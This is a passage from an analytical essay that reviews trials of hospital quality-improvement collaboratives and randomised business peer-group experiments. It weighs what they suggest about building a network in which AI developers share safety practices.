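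A third NIATx trial had a more encouraging result. It aimed to increase the use of medication for opioid addiction at 75 treatment sites in Florida, Ohio and Wisconsin between 2017 and 2019. Fleddermann, Jacobson and colleagues (2023) report in *Opening the “black box” of organizational coaching for implementation* that both groups prescribed more buprenorphine, one of the main medications, but the coached sites more than doubled their use of it. Use of injectable naltrexone, another medication, did not change notably in either group.

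The coaching in this trial was similar to the group calls in NIATx 200. Several organisations from the same state or region joined each monthly call, shared their problems and worked on solutions with a coach. A group format can therefore accompany real change. Perhaps how the coach ran the calls made the difference. Fleddermann and colleagues analysed 40 of the calls and found that coaches put the most effort into building the organisations' ability to change, for example by giving examples from earlier projects and keeping teams to their plans. They put nearly as much into building relationships, but very little into making the changes last.

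Together, the three trials suggest that organisations benefit from a coach who knows their situation and checks what they have done since the last conversation. The coach may be an outside expert, and might in principle be a peer. An AI company would find it harder than a clinic to let a rival's employee coach it, because a coach needs to see how the organisation works from the inside.

### Why procedures improve more often than outcomes

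The NIATx trials mostly measured how clinics worked, such as how quickly they saw patients. Hospital collaboratives often aim to save lives, which is harder to do and to detect. Horbar and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2004 on the use of surfactant, a drug that helps premature babies breathe. Newborn units in the collaborative gave the drug much sooner after birth than the comparison units, but they did not have detectably fewer deaths.

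Peden and colleagues also had a disappointing result in 2019 with EPOCH, a stepped-wedge trial in British hospitals. Helping hospitals to follow a recommended set of steps did not improve survival after emergency abdominal surgery. *Improving access and efficiency of ischemic stroke treatment across four Canadian provinces*, the protocol for another stepped-wedge trial, acknowledges that the Breakthrough model has had mixed results.

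One reason is that staff control procedures directly. A hospital can decide to give a drug within an hour, but survival also depends on the illness, the patient's age and the rest of the treatment. A collaborative's effect therefore shrinks at each step between the meeting and the patient.

A large improvement in practice can produce a much smaller change in deaths. Suppose that 10% of patients die without a certain treatment and 8% die with it. If a collaborative raises the share of patients who receive the treatment from 40% to 60%, a large success by the standards of this field, deaths fall from 9.2% to 8.8%.

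A simple comparison of two groups of patients would need about 95 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in treatment, and about 80,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the change in deaths. A real trial would need even more, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results. Most trials that find better procedures but no fall in deaths are therefore too small to show whether lives were saved.

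Sometimes staff record using a procedure more often, but patients do no better. Staff may be carrying it out badly, it may help less in ordinary hospitals than it did in the original research, or staff may have only started to record something they were already doing. These explanations have different remedies, and a trial that measures only the recorded use of the procedure cannot distinguish them.

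The worst harms from AI are too rare for a trial with AI developers to count, so the trial would need good evidence from elsewhere that the practice works.

### What the reviews counted

For their 2008 review, *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives*, Schouten and colleagues examined 1,104 articles and found only nine studies that compared a collaborative with a control group. Seven reported an effect on at least some of their measures. Two of the nine were randomised, and one of these found an effect.

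An independent appraisal of *Evidence for the impact of quality improvement collaboratives* judged the review generally well conducted and supported its cautious conclusion that the effects were uncertain and might at best be moderate. In an editorial on the review, *Effects of quality improvement collaboratives*, Lindenauer (2008) argued that the usual methods of medical research are poorly suited to measuring these effects. This is a fair warning about rigid designs, since a coach has to adapt to each organisation. But NIATx 200 randomised 201 clinics and still let each one choose its own changes, so the difficulty is not a good reason to do without trials.

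Ten years later, Wells and colleagues (2018) found 220 studies of collaboratives, of which 64 met their minimum design standards. Ten were cluster-randomised trials, 24 compared changes in members and non-members, and 30 relied on repeated measurements before and after the programme began. The other 156 studies, about 70% of the total, could not show whether the collaboratives caused any change. Many well-known programmes, including the one in Michigan's intensive care units, have no randomised comparison.

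According to a summary by NIHR, the British government's funder of health research, at least one of the main measures improved in 53 of the 64 studies (83%). This is a generous definition of success, because a study that tests five unrelated measures has a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant change in at least one of them, in either direction, even if the collaborative has no effect. Wells and colleagues also used a stricter definition, significant improvement in at least half of the main measures, which 73% of the studies met.

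Neither percentage shows how large the improvements were. A study in which waiting times fell by an hour counts the same as one in which they fell by a week. The percentages also combine studies with strong and weak designs. They do not mean that a new collaborative has a 73% or 83% chance of working.

Some failures are probably missing from the review. NIHR thinks a tendency to report positive findings is likely to have biased it. The people who run a collaborative often evaluate it too, and they have little to gain from writing up a disappointing project.

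Suppose that 100 collaboratives are evaluated and exactly half succeed. If the organisers publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the journals will contain 45 successes and 15 failures, so a reviewer who reads every report will find that 75% are positive. These numbers are invented, but selective publication could likewise make a success rate like the one Wells and colleagues found much higher than the rate among all collaboratives.

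The evidence on lasting benefits and cost-effectiveness deserves the same suspicion. Eight of the 64 studies continued to collect data for at least six months after the programme, and all eight found that the improvements had lasted. Four examined cost-effectiveness, and all four had favourable results. Collaboratives may be durable and good value, but teams were probably also more willing to do follow-up and cost analysis when they already had a success to report.

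Registering a trial publicly before it begins helps guard against unpublished failures, because others can notice if the results never appear. Neither of the two trials with clear dates was registered in advance. The first NIATx 200 clinics began work in October 2007, but the trial was not registered until July 2009. The Washington trial recruited its organisations in 2016 and was registered in January 2017. Both teams published their results, including unfavourable ones, but a trial abandoned before registration could have gone unnoticed.

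Vague reporting also makes the successes hard to copy. Nadeem, Olin and colleagues (2013) reviewed the components of collaboratives but could not identify which ones led to better care. They saw some promise for improving procedures and called for more controlled research on results for patients. There was even less evidence in mental health care. *A Literature Review of Learning Collaboratives in Mental Health Care* covered articles from 1995 to 2013 and found only one study with a comparison group.

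Gotham, Paris and Hoge (2022) wrote in *Learning Collaboratives* that nobody had still established what each element of a collaborative contributes. NIATx 200 remains unusual for having tried. Designers of a network for AI developers can copy the Breakthrough model's timetable and meetings, but they will have to guess which of them matter unless they vary them deliberately and record the results.

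## Large hospital safety programmes observed without randomisation

The best-known success of a hospital network, the Keystone ICU project, was not a randomised trial. In October 2003 Michigan's hospital association and researchers from Johns Hopkins University invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit to join. One of the project's main aims was to prevent infections from central venous catheters, tubes that deliver drugs and fluids into a large vein close to the heart. Bacteria on these tubes can enter the bloodstream directly. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that such infections cause up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

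### What Michigan's hospitals did

The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers when inserting a catheter, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin if possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. American public health guidelines already recommended all five, so the network was spreading solutions that others had found.

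Each unit put the supplies on a single cart and used a checklist. Nurses were to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. At least one doctor and one nurse led the work in each unit. They learned how through conference calls every other week, coaching from the researchers and statewide meetings twice a year. The units also adopted other safety measures at about the same time, including a daily goals sheet and a programme against pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

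Every month, an infection-control specialist from outside the unit's staff used a national definition of infection to report the number of infections, along with the number of days that patients had catheters in place. The programme fed the results back to the units. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that each hospital could compare its rate with that of the whole group, but the other hospitals were not named.

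In all, 103 units supplied data, and the participating units held 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Their infection rates, measured per 1,000 catheter-days, fell quickly.

| | Before | 0–3 months after | 16–18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with data | 55 | 96 | 70 |
| Median rate | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean rate | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Rate relative to before, adjusted for type of hospital | 1 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

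The last row gives the paper's main result, a 66% reduction. The median of zero is better known but less informative, because more than half the units could report zero while infections continued at a steady rate. A typical unit had about 450 catheter-days in three months. At a true rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.63 infections in that time and have none in about 53% of such periods.

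The mean rate before the programme was 7.7, although three-quarters of the units had rates of 4.8 or lower, so a few units with very high rates must have raised it. Regression to the mean in those units may be one reason why the mean fell by 82%, more than the adjusted figure.

### Gaps in the Michigan evidence

Of the 103 units, 48 had no data from before the programme, mostly because they started straight away. This is less of a concern because Pronovost and colleagues found an even larger reduction, of 85%, when they looked only at the 53 units with continuous data.

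The lack of a comparison group is more serious. The researchers did not collect infection rates from units that did not take part, and they could not randomise the start dates because every team wanted to choose its own. They argue that nobody saw similarly large drops in infection rates outside Michigan at the time. They also lacked the resources to watch staff insert catheters, so they do not know how much more often staff followed the five practices.

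There is better evidence about the purchase of chlorhexidine. When the project began, 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. In April 2004 the organisers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives, explaining the evidence and asking them to stock it. Six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it, and 43 had it on the carts. The before and after counts don't measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that a letter to the person who controls the budget spread at least one practice quickly. The hospitals may not have needed to learn much from one another to make this change.

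### England tries to match the result

In April 2009 a British government agency began Matching Michigan, a two-year programme that used much the same practices and advice. It recruited more than 200 intensive care units in England, which joined in four groups at different times. The first three groups were regional, and the fourth was made up of units that could not join earlier.

The average rate in adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all groups by the end. This brought England close to Michigan's rate of 1.4. Researchers running a before-and-after study would have judged the programme a success.

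Units joined in staggered groups. Each new group started with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training, so units waiting to join had been improving about as fast as those already trained. The decline did not speed up after units were trained in the new practices. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme did not try to prevent them.

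A background trend is the most obvious explanation. The English health service had promoted nearly the same catheter practices since 2007, as part of a long campaign against hospital infections that included compulsory reporting and inspections. Many units had already made the changes the programme recommended.

Leakage could have produced the same pattern. The programme's materials were on a public website from the start, and intensive care doctors around the world had heard about the Michigan programme. Units on the waiting list may have copied the practices, or tried harder to avoid looking bad when they joined. In that case, the demonstration spread safety practices, but joining the programme added little.

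Infections may also have fallen less than the figures suggest. Staff find a bloodstream infection by testing a blood sample, so a unit that tests less often will record fewer infections. In a check of 17 English units, the rate of testing ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 blood tests per 100 patient-days. Outside reviewers agreed with the units' classification of about 94% of the positive tests they examined, but they could not find infections that nobody had tested for.

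Chopra and Shojania, in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, consider a change in testing a plausible explanation for much of England's improvement. Doctors who believe they have prevented a complication are less likely to test for it, even if they don't intend to manipulate the figures. Similarly, an AI developer that has just adopted a safeguard might search less hard for the failures it was meant to prevent, and so report fewer of them.

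### What this does to the Michigan claim

England's result shows that a fall as large as Michigan's can happen among units that have not yet joined a programme. Michigan's researchers had no way to detect such a fall, so their study doesn't show that the network caused the whole 66% reduction.

But the English results don't show that the Michigan programme had no effect. England started with about half of Michigan's average infection rate, and its hospitals already knew the practices. Fewer than one in five Michigan hospitals had chlorhexidine in their kits when the project began, so Michigan had more left to change. Michigan's success may even have caused part of the English trend.

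Two later studies also support the programme. One used American Medicare records to compare deaths among patients aged 65 and over at 95 Michigan hospitals in the project and 364 hospitals in the surrounding region. Between 13 and 22 months after the programme began, the odds of dying in hospital had fallen by 24% in the Michigan group and 16% in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The comparison hospitals therefore improved two-thirds as much as Michigan's, but relative to where each group started, the odds of death were still about 10% lower in Michigan.

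That study covers the whole Keystone project, so the extra benefit could have come from the project's other safety measures. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more in Michigan.

The other study is a cluster-randomised trial of the programme outside Michigan, published by Marsteller and colleagues in 2012. Dixon-Woods and colleagues report that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the background trend. This is the best reason to believe that the programme works, but it does not show that the hospitals needed a network, because the programme also includes the safety practices, coaching and feedback.

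Chopra and Shojania cite evidence that chlorhexidine and a full sterile drape alone can reduce infections about as much as the whole package. If so, the changes in teamwork and culture may have caused little of the improvement. A network might still help persuade hospitals to buy the antiseptic, but this is a smaller and cheaper task than changing how doctors and nurses work together.

### Other programmes, with and without comparisons

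Landon, Wilson and McInnes (2004) evaluated a collaborative of American HIV clinics, using the records of 9,986 patients to compare 44 participating clinics with 25 others of similar size, type and location. The participating clinics' lead in viral control was too small to distinguish from chance, and their screening and preventive treatment did not improve detectably more either.

The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 14 percentage points for the collaborative's lead in viral control. That range includes no effect, but also a benefit large enough to matter a good deal to patients.

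In *Creating the Evidence Base for Quality Improvement Collaboratives*, Mittman (2004) points out that two of the eight measures would have looked like clear successes without the comparison clinics. He also notes that government contracts required some clinics to take part. This makes the study more relevant to laggards than most evaluations of volunteers, but reluctant members may have reduced the average benefit.

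McInnes, Landon and Wilson (2007) found that 79% of directors in the collaborative compared their data with other clinics, against 54% in the comparison group, but they describe the overall changes in how the clinics worked as modest. Comparing results is therefore probably not enough to improve care, at least when a clinic lacks the staff or systems to act on what it finds.

Solutions for Patient Safety, a large network of American children's hospitals, has reported better results, with several kinds of harm to patients becoming less common among its members. But this mainly compares members with their own past, so, as in Michigan, the network may not have caused the improvement. Children's hospitals were under pressure to improve safety whether or not they belonged to a network.

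The US government's Hospital Engagement Networks helped hospitals across the country reduce common harms, and officials claimed large savings. In 2014 Pronovost, who had led the Michigan study, and the health policy researcher Ashish Jha publicly criticised those claims as based on weak measurement.

Savings are especially easy to exaggerate because they combine several uncertain numbers. Suppose a network's members record 1,000 fewer catheter infections, but 700 of these would have been avoided without the network. Pronovost and colleagues cite costs of about $12,000 to $54,000 per infection. Counting all 1,000 at the highest cost gives savings of $54 million, while counting only the other 300 at the lowest cost gives $3.6 million. If hospitals also define or look for infections differently, even the figure of 1,000 is unreliable.

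### Why some units changed

*Explaining Michigan* offers six explanations for the programme's success. Hospitals joined because others were joining. Frequent meetings created a community whose members did not want to let one another down, and staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve. The checklist and other tools changed who was responsible for what. Infection data kept units under pressure, and the organisers were prepared to confront those that did not cooperate.

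Two of the paper's five authors had run the programme, and nobody had done fieldwork while it was under way. The paper's six explanations are therefore informed hypotheses about a success it took as given. Fieldwork in England provided a partial check, with about 910 hours of observation in 19 intensive care units and interviews with 98 members of staff. Among the 17 units in Matching Michigan, staff in one said that it had transformed their work, those in five credited it with strengthening earlier efforts, and those in 11 attributed little change to it.

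All 19 units knew and used the recommended catheter practices, including those where the programme had little influence and the two that had not joined. But only eight of the 17 participating units understood that staff were meant to use the checklist while inserting the catheter, and only two always used it that way. A survey that recorded only whether units had "a checklist" would not have shown this.

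#### Shared outcome data

Seeing their own infection figures could shock staff into acting. In the unit that changed most, staff had not thought they had a problem until they saw how high their infection rate was. Later figures showed them that their changes were working.

The same kind of information had little effect elsewhere. Some units dismissed a high rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to improve, even when they had not counted carefully enough to know. Only three of the 17 units displayed their rates where all staff could see them.

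Both programmes let units compare their infection rates with others', so the English experience shows that comparison alone does not guarantee change. Neither programme randomly assigned which members received the data, which would have been a proper test. A later French guideline, *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters*, suggests that belonging to a surveillance network reduces infections, but labels this expert opinion and cites only two quasi-experimental studies that directly support it.

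AI developers would find this part of the Michigan model hard to copy. They have no agreed metric comparable to infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and in a network with only a few companies, members could probably guess which company each anonymous result came from.

#### Peer pressure

Members of the Michigan programme met often. Up to 500 people attended its residential workshops, where hospital teams gradually took over much of the agenda and talked openly about problems, such as colleagues who refused to follow the rules. In England, each group had two training events, and its units did not meet again after that. The organisers stopped holding conference calls because few people joined.

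The difference may have weakened peer pressure in England. Staff there mostly believed that their own unit's practices were normal, and they had little contact with other units that could have corrected them. Many also saw the programme as a government order, whereas hospital staff in Michigan felt more strongly that the project was theirs.

The Michigan organisers used pressure as well as goodwill. If a unit failed to send in its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive and, if that did not work, asked the unit to leave the programme. No hospital withdrew. Nurses could also phone the organisers if a doctor insisted on inserting a catheter improperly. No nurse called, but some found that threatening to call was enough.

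A voluntary network can therefore have sanctions if members value their place in it. But the two programmes differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much the meetings or the sanctions contributed. England also had a different health system, a lower starting rate and a tired workforce that had seen many earlier campaigns. NIATx 200, which did vary the parts of its programme, is a reason not to give the meetings too much credit.

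#### Local leadership

Dixon-Woods and colleagues think agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how the unit responded to Matching Michigan. In the transformed unit, a young consultant asked nurses to watch him insert catheters and interrupt if he made a mistake. Junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. In less successful units, some consultants rejected small requirements such as wearing a hat and mask, and the juniors followed their example.

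Some local leaders also used the programme to get changes they already wanted. One senior nurse called it "merely a hook". The national programme gave these leaders authority and a reason to ask for money, even if they learned little from it. An AI company's safety staff might use an industry network in the same way when arguing with colleagues who want to release a model sooner.

Leadership is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is what staff in 17 units said had caused the changes. Staff may praise a leader because a project went well. A unit with strong leaders might also have improved without the programme, in which case leadership would explain the unit's success but not any effect of the network. Researchers in these studies did not randomly assign better leaders or leadership training to some units.

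In a 2020 review of the conditions for success, Zamboni and colleagues describe similar influences, including teamwork, problem-solving skills and pressure from other teams. Finding the same explanation in many programmes makes it more credible, but it is still untested if the original studies never varied the feature in question.

### Whether the gains lasted

*Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* followed the participating units after the first study ended, and *Explaining Michigan* reports that the reductions in infections lasted for another 18 months. That makes about three years in total, longer than most evaluations of collaboratives cover.

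Members' infection rates can stay low even after they lose their advantage over hospitals that never joined. For example, members might stay at 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days while non-members fall from 3 to 1.4. The follow-up had no comparison group, so it could not show whether non-members had caught up. Later figures are even harder to interpret because Medicare began requiring hospitals to report these infections or risk losing 2% of their payments, as the trade newsletter article *Keystone ICU program reduces patient mortality* describes.

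England made its temporary programme more permanent. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* reports that a collaboration of several professions formed in 2011 to build a standardised national system for tracking infections. Continued measurement may help keep improvements from fading by alerting staff when infection rates rise. Researchers could test this by randomising when each unit stops receiving meetings, coaching or feedback and continuing to measure infections in all of them, but none of these programmes ended that way.

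## Experiments with firms and farms: demonstrations, peer groups and rivalry

A company that shows others how it works may help a competitor. Hospitals seldom have to worry about this, so experiments with businesses are a closer guide to what AI developers might do. In several of these experiments, researchers randomly assigned managers to groups.

### Monthly meetings in Nanchang

The largest of these experiments took place in Nanchang, in south-eastern China. In 2013 a government agency invited the city's young small and medium-sized firms to join business associations, and about 5,400 expressed interest. Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, randomly selected 2,820 of them. They put 1,500 into groups of about ten and told the other 1,320 there was no room. The average firm was just over two years old and had 36 employees.

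The groups met once a month for a year. Members usually took turns hosting and showing the others around their firm, and the group then spent hours discussing subjects such as borrowing, hiring and marketing. Average attendance was 87%. Managers who attended at least ten meetings and answered the surveys received a government certificate, which gave them a reason to come. Firms in the comparison group could earn the same certificate by answering the surveys, so it does not explain the differences between those firms and the ones that met.

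By the end of the year, the meetings had raised sales by 8.1% relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%. A year after the meetings ended, the difference was 10.3%. Profits also rose, by about a quarter of the comparison group's average in the first year.

Cai and Szeidl scored each firm's management with 19 questions. The score was about 0.2 standard deviations higher among firms in the groups, both at the end of the programme and a year later. Firms improved most in how they attracted and rewarded good staff and how they documented and developed their processes. They improved less in how they evaluated employees and only slightly in how they delegated decisions. The meetings had no detectable effect on whether firms gave employees clear targets and responsibilities.

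To check whether managers had simply learned to give better answers, the researchers also asked one worker at each of 739 firms about practices such as staff evaluation and bonuses. The workers' answers showed an improvement of about the same size. This is better evidence of implementation than most hospital collaboratives have, and it required only one extra interview per firm.

Some of the growth in sales came from finding new customers and suppliers through the group rather than from learning. The researchers put 466 of the managers into a second group that met only once. During the year, managers did business with an average of 1.2 more members of their regular group than of the one-off group. These business ties help a firm grow but don't spread a safety practice. The regular meetings also built trust, which a safety network would need. In a hypothetical game, managers entrusted almost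 four times as much money to a member of their regular group as to someone they had met once.

There is also good evidence that the other members mattered, not just the attention from researchers and officials. Among firms in the groups, those that happened to have peers 10% larger than average sold about 1% more. Larger firms were probably better run or better connected, so other members gained more from meeting them.

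### What managers told their competitors

In February 2014 the researchers phoned and texted some of the managers about two little-known financial products. One was a government grant of up to 200,000 yuan (about $32,000) for the firm. The other was a savings product for the manager personally, which paid almost 7% a year when similar products paid 4 to 5%. Nobody received the message in about a third of the groups, half the members did in another third, and 80% did in the rest. The researchers drew the recipients separately for each product.

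Among managers who had not received the message, having at least one informed member in their group raised applications for the grant by 29 percentage points and for the savings product by 35 points. It made little difference whether half the group knew or 80%, so a network may not need to brief every member directly.

The researchers next divided the groups by the average number of competitors a member had in its group. The figures below are the percentage-point increases in applications from having an informed member.

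| | Groups with fewer competitors | Groups with more competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Government grant | 41 | 20 |
| Savings product | 34 | 36 |

Competition halved the spread of news about the grant but had no clear effect on news about the savings product. A grant could help a rival's business, while a good savings account helps only its owner. If managers in the more competitive groups had just talked less, news of both products should have spread less. They seem to have been selective about what they shared, much as the model of conversations between rivals predicts.

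The 21-point drop for the grant is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 35 points. Cai and Szeidl also identified competitors by asking managers at the end of the year, after the managers had shared the news or kept it to themselves. Chance largely determined how many rivals each group contained, but assigning competition directly would have been cleaner. Hardy and McCasland did this in Ghana and, as Cai and Szeidl report, a new weaving technique spread less when the experimenters created more competition between firms.

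The managers in Nanchang held back even though a tip was unlikely to lead to a rival taking their customers. More than 30,000 small firms had opened in the city in three years, and only 37 of the 458 applicants from the meeting groups won a grant. Frontier developers, by contrast, compete with a few companies they know well, and one useful method could matter a great deal, so rivalry might reduce sharing among them by much more than half.

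Two findings are more encouraging. News of the grant still spread in the more competitive groups, though less often. And firms with more competitors in their group did not gain detectably less from the meetings overall, perhaps because similar firms give more relevant advice. But a manager can pass on news of a grant in one sentence, while teaching someone to run a difficult test takes much longer and gives the teacher many more chances to leave something out.

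### Group consulting in Colombia

The groups in Nanchang ran themselves, whereas consultants led the groups in a programme paid for by the Colombian government. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) compared this programme with ordinary one-to-one consulting among 159 makers of car parts, which had an average of 59 employees. Consultants first spent two weeks at every firm, scored it on 141 management practices and recommended improvements. The researchers then assigned 53 firms to individual consulting, 53 to groups and 53 to no further help.

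The groups had three to eight firms each. Each firm sent the staff responsible for the day's subject, so finance and production managers met their counterparts from other firms. The consultants could not watch every change, so they asked members to bring photographs of their changes. They also visited each firm once a month.

| | Individual consulting | Group consulting |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant hours per firm | 500 | 408, mostly shared |
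| Cost per firm | $28,950 | $10,500 |
| Firms that completed it, out of 53 | 46 | 36 |
| Effect on management score a year later | +9.6 points | +8.5 points |
| Effect on sales over the next three to four years | +5 to 13%, not significant | +28 to 33% |

The management score runs from 0 to 100, and the two effects on it are too close to tell apart. Firms in the comparison group also improved, from an average of 47 before the programme to 56 by 2015, which Iacovone and colleagues attribute to the initial diagnosis and repeated requests for data. As in Washington's addiction clinics, being assessed may have prompted much of the improvement. Group consulting added 8.5 points beyond the comparison group's gain.

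Individual and group consulting improved much the same practices. Firms made the most progress in setting strategic goals, drawing up a master budget and tracking their performance, and the least in human resources and logistics. Group consulting was better than individual consulting at spreading preventive maintenance of machines. Estimates of the effect of group consulting on profits range from 5% to 26%, and only some are statistically significant.

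Group consulting seems to have been at least as good as individual consulting, at about a third of the cost. Individual coaching beat group calls in NIATx 200, but the clinics in that trial were offered only 18 hours of calls, while the Colombian firms had hundreds of hours with consultants, mostly face to face. Groups can probably work if they are intensive and somebody checks on progress. Every group in the Colombian trial had consultants, so the trial cannot show what the firms would have achieved by themselves.

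Iacovone and colleagues also found no sign that firms had copied the best performer in their group. A firm was no more likely to improve a practice if another member already did it well. Instead, members tended to improve the same practices at the same time. When the rest of the group moved up by one point on a five-point scale, a firm moved up by about 0.1 points.

This is weak evidence against the idea of a demonstration network. A firm had a fellow member with top marks for the practice in question in only 13% of cases, so there was often nobody to copy. The researchers also did not assign firms to particular groups at random, and members may have improved together only because their consultants covered the same topics.

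The benefits lasted unusually long. Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney followed the firms through government records in *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (2026). Innovations for Poverty Action, the non-profit that helped to run the trial, reports in its summary, *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia*, that firms assigned to groups were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to survive than those in the comparison group. Among survivors, sales were 55% higher and profits 48% higher. The estimated effects of individual consulting were about half as large and too imprecise to be sure of.

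The effect on survival was strongest for the firms that had the worst management a decade earlier. This is one of the few hints in these experiments that a group can help laggards, at least those willing to join. It also means the figures for surviving firms may be too low, because group consulting kept some weak firms in business that would otherwise have dropped out of the average.

Rivalry played little part in the programme. The organisers meant to keep direct competitors out of the same group, and the firms made such different products that the organisers could group them mainly by location. The firms barely knew one another before the programme; a survey found 15 business links between them out of a possible 21,804.

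### Brief contact between African managers

Lighter contact spread much less. In 2011, Fafchamps and Quinn recruited 345 managers in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Zambia to judge a competition for young entrepreneurs (*Networks and Manufacturing Firms in Africa*, 2016). A random draw decided who would sit on a committee and who would mark business plans alone. Most committees had five or six members, who met three times to hear the contestants and agree on a ranking. The managers' firms had about six permanent employees on average.

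A few months later, Fafchamps and Quinn checked whether firms had taken up any of 20 practices that their fellow judges already used. Two had spread, namely registering for value-added tax (VAT) and having a business current account. A firm's chance of being VAT-registered rose by about 7 percentage points for each fellow judge whose firm was registered, and its chance of having a business current account rose by about 4 points for each fellow judge who had one. The researchers did not detect any spread in the other 18 practices, which included advertising, exporting, staff training and new products. They did not measure profits.

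The VAT result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many practices at once. The bank account result is less convincing, and accounts may have spread only because firms that register for VAT need one to receive refunds.

VAT registration is the most interesting of the 20 for AI because firms don't usually register to become more productive. All three governments were tightening enforcement at the time. In Ethiopia, four businessmen went to jail after tax officials posed as customers and bought a plastic item worth about $1.50. Managers therefore had an urgent reason to ask others what they were doing about VAT. The experiment cannot show whether registration would have spread without the threat of punishment, but the result fits the prediction that peers help to spread a costly practice once a law makes it worth adopting.

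The managers were no more likely to follow firms in their own industry than firms in other industries, and the size of the firm they followed made little difference. Fafchamps and Quinn think they picked up ideas from whoever they happened to talk to. Most changes take longer than a few months, so a later survey might have found more.

### Paying farmers to demonstrate

None of these managers was assigned to teach others. Demonstration in Knapp's sense needs someone to try a practice first and then show it to others, and that person bears most of the burden. In *Social Learning and Incentives for Experimentation and Communication*, BenYishay and Mobarak (2019) tested whether rewarding such people would help.

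The researchers worked in Malawi, mainly on pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that only about 12% of farmers had heard of the technique and that even they did not know enough to use it. In some villages, the government's agricultural advisers chose five ordinary "peer farmers" as demonstrators, with help from local focus groups. In others, the demonstrator was a more prominent "lead farmer". The researchers randomised who taught and whether the demonstrators would receive a small reward for good results.

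The rewards made the demonstrators try harder, and they became more likely to use the new techniques themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* reports that rewarding peer farmers increased adoption more than any other version of the programme. Where rewarded peer farmers were the first to learn pit planting, maize yields in the village rose by 11%, according to Devpolicy's *Can social networks lead to more cost effective aid* (2013). The neighbours therefore benefited, and the demonstrators weren't just talking them into something to earn the reward.

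Having five peer farmers probably does not fully explain their success, since they also did better in very large villages than lead farmers did in smaller ones. BenYishay and Mobarak found that farmers were most persuaded by people who farmed in conditions like their own. According to Devpolicy, the peer farmers whose land and supplies were most like their neighbours' achieved the largest gains, provided they had been offered a reward.

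This directly addresses one part of the free-riding problem. Although farmers had useful knowledge to share and neighbours who wanted it, a small reward still made a large difference. CDEP's *Barriers to Social Learning Among Smallholder Farms* (2022) notes that farmers often know little about what their neighbours do, so unrewarded sharing may be weak in many places.

The extra maize from pit planting covers its cost. It is harder to persuade farmers to use less pesticide, because much of the benefit goes to other people and the farmer risks losing part of the crop. France's DEPHY network faces this problem, which makes it one of the closest agricultural parallels to a safety network. The government set it up around 2010 as part of a national plan to reduce pesticide use. Volunteer farms work in small groups with an adviser, try ways of spraying less and show the results to other farmers.

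How much a farm sprays depends heavily on the weather and that year's pests, so a fair evaluation has to compare members with similar non-members growing the same crops in the same seasons. To find out whether non-members copied members, it also has to compare farms near a member with similar farms further away.

National pesticide use gives a rough idea of how far the practices spread. The plan originally aimed to halve it within ten years, and France missed that target by a wide margin. Some neighbours may have copied what they saw, but a few thousand demonstration farms clearly did not change French farming as a whole.

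### What could work for AI developers

Most of the practices in these experiments made money for the firms that adopted them. In Nanchang, the average firm's extra profit in the first year was more than twice the estimated cost of organising and attending the meetings. In Colombia, consultants thought owners had often passed over good practices because they wrongly believed the practices would be unprofitable. Seeing a practice work at another firm can correct that mistake, but it cannot make an unprofitable practice profitable.

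Some safety practices benefit the developer financially. Better security protects a company's most valuable asset, and a good filter can prevent an expensive scandal. I expect these practices to spread between AI developers much as budgeting spread between makers of car parts. For practices that mainly protect other people, the VAT registration and pesticide cases are better guides, and they suggest that demonstrations need to be backed by a law or a payment.

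The firms in these experiments were also small, and many did not know standard methods. AI developers employ specialists who read the same research, so they have fewer basic gaps in their knowledge. They are more likely to lack practical detail, such as how a rival's team gets a difficult test to give reliable results. Colombia's format, in which specialists met their counterparts, would suit sharing such detail better than meetings of chief executives. The factory tours in Nanchang would be harder to copy, because a visitor from a rival laboratory might learn far more than the host intended.

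Organisers in Colombia could keep competitors apart, but a network of frontier developers consists almost entirely of competitors. The network can still choose its topics, and could start with warnings about new attacks, which are more like the savings product than the grant.

Rewards would also need a different form, because a payment large enough to change how a Malawian farmer spends the week would not influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A network could instead pay for the staff who prepare a demonstration, or share other members' results only with members that give one.

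There are too few frontier developers for an experiment like the one in Nanchang, but organisers could randomise the practices instead of the companies. They might list 20 practices that members have not yet adopted, demonstrate ten chosen at random, and have an outsider check a year later which of the 20 each company was using. Related practices could spread together and blur the comparison, and 20 is a small sample. But the same laws, scandals and competitive pressure would affect both halves of the list, which no comparison between members and non-members can guarantee.

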